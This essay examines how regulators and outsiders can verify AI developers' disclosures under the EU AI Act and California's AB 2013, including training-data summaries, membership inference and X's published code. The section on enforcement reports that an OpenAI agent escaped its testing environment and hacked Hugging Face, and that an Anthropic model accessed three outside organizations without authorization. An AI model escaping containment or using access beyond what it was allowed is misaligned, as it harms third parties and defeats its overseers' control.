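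The developer must give any evidence it has of the model's authenticity, and this item bears directly on verification. For a model that people download, the evidence could be a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A regulator can compute the hash of the public copy and check whether it matches the one the developer gave. For a model that people use over the internet, the form accepts the web address of the service. That is much weaker evidence, because a company can replace the model without changing the address.

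Signatories must update the documentation when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. The old versions could be important in an investigation. If an employee reveals in 2029 how a company really obtained its data in 2026, the AI Office can ask for the documentation the company wrote at the time.

Firms that build on a model get their share of the form's information without having to ask. If they need more to understand the model or meet their own duties, the developer normally has 14 days to reply. The AI Office and national authorities get their share only on request, and they must give a legal basis for each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Under the code, signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing some or all of the form.

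Developers of systemic-risk models who sign the code also send the AI Office a full report on the risks they assessed, their results and their safeguards. Measure 10.2 of the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits them to publishing a summary of the report if, and to the extent that, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

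The condition lets companies argue that a particular summary is unnecessary. California's SB 53 has no such condition for large developers. The difference may be small in practice, because a company that sells the same model in the EU and California will probably write one system card for both.

### When published weights replace documents

Article 53(2) exempts some open-source developers from providing the technical documentation and the information for other firms. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a license that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a license that permits only research or non-commercial use does not count.

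The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open models need the same files as developers of closed ones. It also leaves the other two duties in place, so every open-source developer still needs a copyright policy and a public training summary.

This exchange makes sense for claims about a model's behavior, because anyone who downloads the weights can test it as often as they like, without permission, and learn more than any written description could tell them. But the weights don't show how the developer obtained its data, why it filtered out certain sources or how much energy it used. The developer of a smaller open model may never have to record these things for a regulator. The AI Office can still ask about them, but it may find no records from the time of training to check the answers against.

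### What the makers of high-risk systems must write down

The rules for high-risk systems cover, among other things, tools for hiring and managing workers, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. According to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, these rules are needed because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a particular result. That makes it hard to tell whether someone applying for a job or a public benefit was treated unfairly.

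Article 11 requires the provider of such a system to prepare technical documentation before selling it and to keep the documentation up to date. Annex IV requires this documentation to cover much more than a model card does. The provider must describe how it designed the system and chose its data, how people can oversee the system, why its performance metrics are suitable, how it manages risks and how it will monitor the system after sale. The documentation must also include test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The signatures let an investigator trace a test result to a particular person, which is one of O'Neill's conditions for placing trust well.

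For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider decides whether its own system meets the requirements. An authority may read the file for the first time after something has gone wrong. Under Article 21, the provider must respond to a reasoned request by handing over everything needed to show that the system conforms, along with any automatic logs under its control. Article 74 also gives the authority access to the training and test data, and to the source code if other methods of checking have failed. An inspector with the test data could rerun the provider's tests and might get a different result.

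The employer, as the deployer, gets instructions for use. Article 13 requires the provider to supply them, and requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may fail and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. If the tool gives an applicant 62 points out of 100, the employer should be able to find out what the score measures and how much to rely on it.

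An employer could understand the score perfectly and still be relying on a false accuracy figure. It can partly check the figure by comparing the scores of the people it hired with how well they later did the job. But it can't do this for the people it rejected, who might have done just as well, and a small employer will have too few cases to learn much. The national authority can check the figure far better because it has access to the provider's data.

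The rejected applicant has no right to either document. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by such a decision ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Some deployers, such as public bodies, must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and report the results to the national authority. An applicant who wants to challenge the explanation would still need someone else to look at the file.

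The EU has postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the hiring tool, and to August 2, 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. National governments may need the extra time. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes how enforcement is split between the member states and the Commission. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to Gao (2026) in a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

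### The powers to check

A regulator who only read documents could do little more than compare them, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's. The Act gives the Commission powers beyond reading documents for general-purpose models, and the AI Office exercises them on its behalf.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to send a request.

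If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without first finding the paperwork insufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through an API, the interface other software uses to send inputs to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, but this wording seems broad enough to include them.

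Such an evaluation meets the definition of verification. If a developer reports that its model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, the AI Office can set up the attack and see whether the model succeeds. The office would still need to check that it was testing the right model, because a company could connect it to a more cautious version. A careful evaluator would therefore send some of the same inputs through the ordinary public service and compare the results.

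The power is less useful for checking claims about training data. Article 92 gives the AI Office access to the model, whereas national authorities have an explicit right to the datasets behind high-risk systems. The AI Office could ask about the data under Article 91, but another recital says it should monitor compliance with the copyright duties without checking the training data work by work, so the novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book should not expect the AI Office to search for it.

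Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaking the rules, giving misleading information and refusing access for an evaluation, but the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The provider can respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk or take its model off the market.

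In return for these powers, Article 78 requires officials and appointed experts to protect the trade secrets and other confidential business information they receive, including from hackers. Developers have less reason to be vague with a regulator that cannot pass their figures to competitors. But a journalist who asks the AI Office for the same file will probably not get it.

The table compares the Act's main documents with a voluntary model card or system card.

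| Document | Who sees it | Who may test it | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary model card or system card | Anyone | Anyone, as far as their access to the model allows | Criticism; penalties only where another law applies, such as SB 53 |
| Technical documentation on a general-purpose model | AI Office and national authorities, on request | AI Office and its appointed experts | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
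| Information for firms that build on the model | Those firms; AI Office on request | The firms, by using the model; AI Office | Complaint to the AI Office; same maximum fine |
| Public training summary | Anyone | AI Office, mainly through questions; the public only indirectly | Same maximum fine |
| Full safety report on a systemic-risk model | AI Office | AI Office and its appointed experts | Same maximum fine |
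| Technical documentation on a high-risk system (from December 2027) | National authorities, on request | National authorities, with access to data and sometimes code | National fines, and possible withdrawal from the market |
| Instructions for a high-risk system (from December 2027) | Deployers | Deployers, on their own cases; national authorities | National fines, and possible withdrawal from the market |

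The voluntary card has one advantage over the confidential documents in that many people read it. Any of them can spot a slip like the one in OpenAI's system card, but only officials could notice a similar one in the technical documentation.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year before its powers took effect, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff talk with developers about their practices. The European Commission's help desk for the Act describes these talks as the office's "first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough. The help desk expected the talks to intensify after August 2, 2026.

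The AI Office sent AI developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler (2026), a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. He describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says it now expects developers to have their documents ready. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions.

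Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions to Euractiv two days later. According to *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (Euractiv, 2026), the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

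The question about outside evaluators could be especially useful, because a company may report in a system card that an outside group tested a model without saying what the group was allowed to see. If the AI Office collects comparable answers from several companies, it will know how much weight to give such statements. Readers of the cards won't know unless the office publishes what it learns.

The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers published only cursory training summaries, or none. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted companies that had not published the summary or had not answered its informal questions. So after a year of informal contact, some developers had still not published the summary, which is the only document the Act requires them to make public.

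The AI Office also opened three channels for outside information, according to Gao. Anyone can file a complaint about a suspected violation in the areas the office supervises. Firms that build on a model can report a developer that fails to give them proper documentation. People who work with a developer can report violations confidentially. This last channel may be the most valuable for verification, because an employee may know that a statement is false even when nothing in the company's documents shows it.

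Two incidents that summer then tested the new powers. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office judged the documents that both companies had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient and sent them requests for information, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

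A company need not answer any of these questions in a voluntary report about an incident. It chooses what to include, and may leave out how many similar incidents it found. If it gives the Commission a false number, it risks a fine. But the Commission will still depend on the company's own records unless it can compare the number with outside evidence, such as evidence from the organizations that the models attacked.

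It is also unclear how far the Act covers such cases. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reported that legal experts were questioning the extent of the regulators' powers, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on a site that follows AI incidents, notes a dispute over whether the Act applies. One likely difficulty is that many of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the EU market, while these incidents happened during testing.

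Critics have complained about the AI Office's pace and capacity. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, said the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU of the hack under the Act. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The AI Office has other staff, but this is a small group to test models from more than a dozen companies that release new versions every few months.

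In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including figures for computing power and evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

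The Commission responds that talks can achieve a lot before formal powers are needed, and that it has prepared to use those powers. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and has called for outside experts to join a workshop on evaluating systemic-risk models. In October Virkkunen said that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies follow the Act. By early December, however, the only publicly known formal steps were requests for information. The Commission had not announced a fine or an evaluation under Article 92.

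Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and it would be reasonable for the AI Office to ask questions before testing models. The staffing problem is more serious, because an expert evaluation of one advanced model can occupy a team for weeks. Even if the AI Office works quickly, it will have to leave most of the claims in its files untested.

### Does an expert regulator solve the problem?

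Supporters of the Act can say that it avoids the main weakness of mandated disclosure. Unlike a mortgage borrower with fifty forms, the AI Office's specialists can ask the developer what a sentence means and compare its answers with its competitors'. They can also see figures that a company would never publish. On this view, it hardly matters that the public could not understand Annex XI, because they don't have to read it.

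This is a largely convincing answer to the problem of comprehension. Judging whether a company protects its weights well against theft, for example, requires both expertise and secret information, and publishing the full answer would help thieves. Disclosure to a regulator is probably the only sensible arrangement for such claims.

The opposing view is that the Act moves the problem of trust from the developer to the regulator. This is O'Neill's objection to intermediaries. The public cannot see the documents and currently sees very little of what the regulator does with them. When Virkkunen announced the first requests, she did not say which companies had received them. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had, and none replied immediately. If the AI Office later takes no action against a company, outsiders won't know whether it tested the company's claims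 and found them true or lacked the staff to check them.

The Act provides some checks on the regulator. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a risk and prompt it to act. An advisory forum co-chaired by a digital rights advocate heard about the office's enforcement work in November. A company can ask the Court of Justice to review a fine, but Article 101 gives the public no way to contest a decision not to impose one. The Act gives independent researchers no right to examine a model or its documents, although the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to get data from large online platforms.

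Each view is right about some claims. When a claim concerns trade secrets or security, the public has to trust somebody, and a regulator deserves more trust than the developer because it has no product to sell. Reporting to a regulator also makes a false statement riskier for the company, even if the public never hears of it. Secrecy is harder to justify for claims about a model's ordinary behavior, since outsiders could often check these themselves if they knew exactly which test the developer had run on which version.

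The AI Office could ask outsiders to take less on trust without publishing the files. Diners in Los Angeles can see a restaurant's inspection grade in its window without seeing the inspector's notes. The AI Office could similarly announce which version of a model it had tested, which of the developer's claims it had examined, and whether its results agreed with them. This would reveal few trade secrets, and it would let outside researchers repeat some of the tests and check the regulator's own statements.

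## Training data: published summaries and open datasets

California has required a counterpart to the EU AI Act's public training summary since AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. Shen and colleagues trace both requirements partly to academics who campaigned for standard labels on datasets.

One such label is the data card, or datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, proposed that dataset builders answer standard questions about why they built a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what uses it suits. A data card describes one dataset, which readers can often download and compare with the card. The legal summaries cover all of a model's training data, and readers usually have nothing to compare them with.

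### What the EU and California require

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a form with three sections. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model, and chooses one of three broad ranges for the amount of text, images or other content. The second lists the sources of the data. The third describes how the developer respected legal limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content. The form covers every stage of training, including later adjustments to a finished model.

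The level of detail required depends on the data's source, mainly to protect trade secrets. Developers must name large public datasets. They don't have to say much about licensed data, because the rights holders already know about the deal. They can describe other private datasets in general terms unless the public already knows of them. They never have to reveal the exact mixture of data.

For data scraped from the web, developers must describe their crawlers (the programs that collect pages), the collection period and the kinds of sites crawled. They must also list the top 10 percent of domain names, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent or the top 1,000.

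Suppose a crawler took text from 20 million domains, so the list names two million of them. The novelist could look for the fan site that carries long extracts from her book. If the site is listed, the developer took a relatively large amount from it, but she still won't know whether that included the extracts. If it isn't listed, the crawler may still have scraped it as one of the other 18 million. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped an unlisted domain, but developers are free to refuse.

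The newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) sets out the 12 topics that California's law covers. The law applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, whatever the size of the company, with exceptions for some security, aviation and military systems.

| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Standard form | Any format, on the developer's website |
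| Sources | Large public datasets, top scraped domains, general descriptions of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Size | One of three broad ranges for each type of content | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| Copyright | Steps to respect limits on text and data mining | Whether the data include protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Personal data | Use of data from the developer's own users | Whether the data include personal or aggregate consumer information |
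| Synthetic data (made by AI) | Names of any models on the market that produced them | Whether the developer used any |

The California bill was originally stricter. According to Shen and colleagues, legislators changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" after opponents complained of vague terms and threats to trade secrets. They later allowed general ranges for the number of data points and limited the law to generative AI.

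### What developers have published

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, of Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, looked for training data summaries written for the EU. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), reports finding none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, and four from smaller developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. Microsoft had also posted a "Data Summary" for its Phi-4 model that resembled the EU form but did not mention the EU AI Act.

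The researchers could have missed a summary published in an unusual place, because the EU has no central site for the summaries. But the news outlet Euractiv also found few summaries that month, and Google and OpenAI told it they were still working out what the rules required. A missing summary was not necessarily a violation, since providers have until August 2027 to publish one for models already on the market in August 2025.

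Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents on up to 242 points each. The Swiss summary, for the Apertus family of models, did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. For example, when asked whether it had used public data for training, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

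These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. Accuracy was one of the criteria, but the graders worked from the documents and do not describe comparing them with any training data, so a developer who invented plausible details could also have earned an A. Bria got an A for usefulness after stating that it trained only on licensed data. That claim matters a great deal to artists, but the EU form requires so little detail about licensed data that Bria could get a high grade without giving them much to check.

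The largest American developers published summaries for California. OpenAI's is short and covers its systems as a group. It lists "publicly available data", data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google's is about as brief and covers products from Search to YouTube. Google states that datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright" and that some contain personal information. Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three, according to Shen and colleagues, and describes some of the company's methods for acquiring and processing data.

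A writer learns very little from these statements. Google says it may have used copyrighted work, but she can't tell whether it used hers, or in which product. The Apertus summary is more helpful because it names public datasets that she can try to search.

The summary is somewhat more useful to a privacy regulator. OpenAI states that it trains on information from users, takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information and lets users opt out. The regulator can compare these statements with the company's privacy notices and ask how the opt-out works, but it can't tell from the summary how much personal information remains.

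The summaries vary most in what researchers can learn from them. OpenAI's summary shows that the company began collecting data around 2018, but not the proportions in which it mixed its sources. SpeakLeash's mentions Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, which is useful to anyone studying how well models handle small languages. But SpeakLeash built its model, Bielik, by modifying a Mistral model. Under the EU rules, a company that modifies a model need only describe the data it added, and Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral, so readers of Bielik's summary can't learn what went into most of the model's training.

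### What each goal would require

Shen and colleagues argue that both laws suffer from a "specification gap", meaning that they require less information than their goals call for. To show this, they distinguish several levels of transparency about data:

- Description: documents about what a dataset contains and how the developer obtained it, including licenses, consent and the pay of data workers.
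- Membership queries: an outsider submits a text, such as a book or web page, and learns whether it is in the training data.
- Samples: the outsider receives part of the data, or the instructions used to generate some of it.
- Full access: the outsider receives all the data for one or more stages of training or testing.

They then match each goal of transparency to the least disclosure that would serve it. The table gives some of their main examples.

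| Goal | Least disclosure needed | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether the data include personal information | Description | A regulator may need the data themselves, or complaints from people whose details the model revealed |
| Learn whether the data include one's own name or likeness | Membership query | The model may reveal that it used them, but can't show that it didn't |
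| Learn whether the data include one's copyrighted work | Membership query | Someone needs the actual data to confirm the answer |
| Judge whether the data represent a population | Large random sample or full access | Examine the data |
| Learn whether the developer licensed its data | Description | Mostly complaints from the owners of the data |
| Learn whether data workers received fair pay | Description | Consumers can't; regulators can collect complaints |

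AB 2013 and the EU template only require descriptions of training data. The novelist needs a membership query, which would tell her whether a particular text was in the data. The EU template's list of domains brings her closer, and voluntary answers about unlisted domains could tell her whether a whole website was used.

The gap is smaller for less ambitious goals. A description can tell consumers whether a chatbot's developer trains on users' conversations. California's legislators wanted to help consumers choose products as well as to ease copyright and privacy problems, so any assessment of the law depends on which of these goals it is judged against. The Commission's approach is harder to defend, because it says the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights but leaves out the individual works.

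A description of the training data could be the wrong tool for some goals. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer with unrepresentative data can give more weight to minority groups during training, so good data are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model. A person worried about discrimination would learn more by testing the model.

### Why the model can't confirm the summary

Suppose a developer states that its training data contain no copyrighted novels, and a novelist with only black-box access to the model wants to prove the developer wrong. She can try two kinds of test.

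A writer who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book can start by asking the model to reproduce passages from it. A failure would prove little, because even researchers who try to extract training text recover only some of it.

She can then try membership inference, which uses a model's behavior to estimate whether a text was in its training data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to the words of texts it was trained on. If the developer lets users see these probabilities, she can compare those for her novel with those for similar writing that the model can't have been trained on, perhaps her own unpublished manuscript.

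A higher score for the published novel would still be ambiguous. Even without training on the book itself, the model could have learned from reviews that quoted its best passages or from students' summaries of every chapter. Membership inference works poorly when sources overlap in this way, and popular books overlap with a lot of other text. The published novel may also be easier to predict because it is more polished or more conventional than the manuscript.

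If the model does recite a page of her book perfectly, that is much stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Ken Liu, who is one of Shen's co-authors, and other researchers. Liu's team trained language models, removed from the data the passages that the models could complete word for word, and trained new models from scratch on the rest. The new models could still complete some of the removed passages, partly because near-copies and shorter fragments remained in the data.

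That result also complicates membership queries. If a developer answers them by searching for long strings of identical words, it can truthfully report that a book is absent even if it trained on a paraphrase, a translation or a copy full of typos. Anyone offering membership queries would have to define what counts as the same text.

Most other statements in a summary are even harder to check by testing the model. Nobody can query a chatbot to find out whether a photographer gave consent or how much a data worker earned. No test could contradict Google's statement that its data "may" include copyrighted material, because the statement is true whether or not the data includes any.

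Authors can plant a canary, a unique invented sentence, in a text before they publish it. If a model later completes the sentence, the author has strong evidence that the developer used the text or a copy of it. Shen and colleagues consider this promising, but developers may be able to filter out canaries, and it is too late to add one to a novel that has already spread across the web.

### Who would catch a false summary

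The second problem Shen and colleagues identify is an "enforcement gap" between what the law requires and what anyone enforces. They divide it into the questions of whether companies publish the summaries and whether the summaries are true.

AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty of its own. The Attorney General would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. According to Popular AI, the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. A writer can also sue, but she must show that the developer's failure to disclose its data cost her money, which is harder than showing that copying her book did. In the EU, the AI Office can impose the same large fines for a missing or false summary as for other violations.

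In early 2026, three large developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had all posted something under California's weaker law, but Blankvoort and colleagues could find nothing from them for the EU. One reason is that EU fines were still months away. Another is probably that a company can satisfy California's law, or at least try to, with a few general paragraphs, while the EU form requires a list of domains. Compliance rates are therefore a poor guide to which law gives the public more information.

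Shen and colleagues are pessimistic that either system can verify whether summaries are true. State agencies employ few AI experts, and the details AB 2013 requires are too general to test with access to the model alone. The AI Office has more expertise and can question developers, but it does not check whether they used particular works.

Copyright lawsuits have gone further. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a federal court allowed the authors suing OpenAI to inspect its training data. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes another case, in which Meta had disclosed only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

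The judge doubted the number because it was implausible, which doesn't prove that Meta used more. But the plaintiffs had a specific figure to challenge and a court that could order Meta to look again. They could not have made this argument if Meta had written only that it used "publicly available magazines". Few writers, though, could afford to sue alone to check a summary.

### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued at the end of 2025 to block California's AB 2013. It argues that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak, is too vague, and takes its property by making it reveal trade secrets. It says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. It has nevertheless published a summary, which names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material.

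On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but he did not think it had shown that it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement, partly because the state would not rule out acting against it.

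xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later. Much depends on how strictly the court reviews the law. xAI wants California to prove that the law is closely tailored to a compelling interest. California wants the more lenient test that courts apply to factual statements about products. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief by that free-speech organization supporting a lenient test, on the ground that the law informs users without unduly burdening xAI's speech. One of xAI's arguments is that the law's exemptions for security and defense make it a restriction based on content, which LawAI, a legal research institute, considers weak.

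In defending the law, the state's lawyers stress that it requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not named a specific secret it would have to publish. This is a reasonable answer to the trade-secret claim, but it also supports critics who think the summaries are too general to help anyone. Danielle Forrest, one of the appeal judges, raised the opposite worry when she asked where the state's power to demand information would end.

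Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine disclosure laws beyond those covering training data. AB 2013 remains in force for now, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend it for xAI while the main case continues.

### Whether summaries change behavior

Even an accurate and well-enforced summary may have little effect, a problem Shen and colleagues call the "impact gap". They argue that summaries will improve companies' behavior only if people can understand them, have better products to choose from, and put enough pressure on developers to change.

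The California summaries do badly on the second condition. A reader who dislikes OpenAI's use of public web data will find that Google and xAI use it too, and it may be impossible to build a model that writes news well without training it on copyrighted articles. Bria is a partial exception, because a design firm that believes Bria's summary can use it to choose an image model trained only on licensed work.

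Disclosure rules can also have perverse effects. Shen and colleagues cite a US law on labeling sesame, an allergen. Companies responded by listing sesame as an ingredient more often, because they were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. Google's "may include" similarly protects the company against the charge of hiding something, and Google could have written it whether copyrighted works made up 1 percent of its data or 90 percent.

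There is little sign yet that the summaries have changed how anyone trains a model. Shen and colleagues judge the California summaries too vague to change training practices, but they wrote shortly after the law took effect. Small developers give slightly more reason for hope. The Apertus team met Blankvoort and colleagues, accepted their criticisms and said it would take them into account in its next summary, which would improve the summary but not necessarily the training data.

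### Searching the data directly

Outsiders can check much more when developers publish the dataset itself. The best-known example is LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. It listed links to more than five billion web images, with their captions, and developers trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the dataset for images of child sexual abuse. He used software to pick out likely entries and compared them with databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so that he didn't have to look at the pictures. He reported more than 3,200 suspected entries, of which child-protection specialists or the fingerprint databases had confirmed about 1,000. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and the databases were incomplete.

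LAION withdrew the dataset that December. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, having removed 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organizations. Thiel's search was verification in the full sense because it would have come out differently if the dataset had been clean. A written summary could not have replaced the search, since LAION itself evidently did not know the images were there. Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it.

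The case is also relevant to xAI's lawsuit. AI researchers argued in a brief supporting AB 2013 that undisclosed training data can conceal illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). That is true, but a developer could publish everything AB 2013 requires and still not know that its data contains such images, and finding them takes access to the data.

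Language models can be open in the same way. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the weights, code and training data of its Olmo models. Its tool OLMoTrace, released in 2025, finds passages in the training data that match an Olmo model's answer word for word and shows the user the documents they came from. A related search engine, infini-gram, lets anyone look up how often a phrase occurs in the data.

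With these tools, the novelist can search the published data for a few distinctive sentences from her book. If she finds them, she knows they were included and can see where they came from. If she doesn't, that is good evidence that the book was left out, although an exact search would miss a translation or a badly scanned copy.

The published data may not be exactly the data that the developer used. Shen and colleagues divide this into two questions: whether the model was trained on the published data, and whether it was trained on anything else. An outsider can test the first by checking whether the model assigns higher probabilities to the published data than to similar new text. Ruling out other data is much harder, because the outsider doesn't know what to look for. Training a second model on the published data and comparing the two would help, but few outsiders could afford to do this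 for a large model.

### The costs of openness

Publishing a dataset can harm the people whose information is in it. Anyone who can search the dataset for a sentence from a novel can also search it for a name and a home address, and the developer can't recall copies that others have already downloaded. LAION-5B was a particularly bad case, because the index that let Thiel find the illegal images could also have led other people to them.

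Publishing training data can also expose a developer to copyright claims. Distributing a collection of books may infringe copyright even if a court would have allowed the developer to train on them privately, and it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Shen and colleagues note that even a summary can increase the risk of a lawsuit, so a company may rationally prefer a small penalty for disclosing too little to a much larger copyright claim.

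Open datasets get more public scrutiny than private ones. Critics faulted LAION for images in its open dataset, but a company with similar images in a private dataset would have escaped that criticism because outsiders could not have inspected it. If disclosure brings lawsuits and bad publicity while secrecy brings a $2,500 penalty, developers will tend to disclose less. Higher penalties for vague or missing summaries would reduce that incentive, as would legal protection for developers who publish their data and promptly fix the problems outsiders find.

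Membership queries could give writers much of what they need without the developer publishing the whole dataset. A novelist would submit her book and learn whether it was in the dataset, but nothing about anyone else's. Developers could reasonably object that the service would cost money to run and that a competitor could send millions of queries to work out what the dataset contains. A stalker could also use it to test guesses about someone's private details, so the operator would have to limit queries and check who was asking.

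The novelist would also have to trust the answer. A developer that had used her book could reply "no", and she couldn't prove otherwise from the model. An independent auditor with access to the data could test the service by submitting texts known to be in the data. If the service missed some of them, the public would know not to rely on a "no".

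## Source code: X's recommendation algorithm

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published much of the code that chooses and orders the posts users see. In an August 2026 statement quoted by Social Media Today, the company told users it wanted them to be able to check for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach and whether the system is fair. A journalist who notices that far fewer strangers are seeing her posts can download the code in a few minutes, but she wants to know whether X is limiting her reach.

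### What X has published

Twitter first released code for its "For You" feed on March 31, 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. BGR's *Making Good On Elon Musk's Promise, Twitter Open Sources Its Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) quotes his "acid test" for the release, which was that independent outsiders should be able to determine, with reasonable accuracy, what the site will probably show to users.

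Twitter's release left out the data, parameters and configurations, along with the code for ads and safety, according to igorbrigadir's guide to the code, *awesome-twitter-algo*. Critics quoted in Robison (2023), *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation*, said that nobody could understand the system without the missing data. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the code highly redacted but saw nothing to suggest that the published parts were fake.

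X did not keep its promise to update this code, Social Media Today reported. In January 2026 it published the code of a new system, based on a model with the same design as the chatbot Grok. Musk promised to release the code again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but the next major update came in May. The fullest release followed on August 13.

| Release | Ranking code | Coefficients for likes, replies and so on | Trained weights | Training data |
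|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Large parts | Yes | No | No |
| January 2026 | Large parts | No | No | No |
| May 2026 | Large parts, in a form outsiders can run | Demonstration values | A small demonstration model | No |
| August 2026 | Most, including code for training the model and filtering posts | Yes | Not those in use | Artificial examples only |

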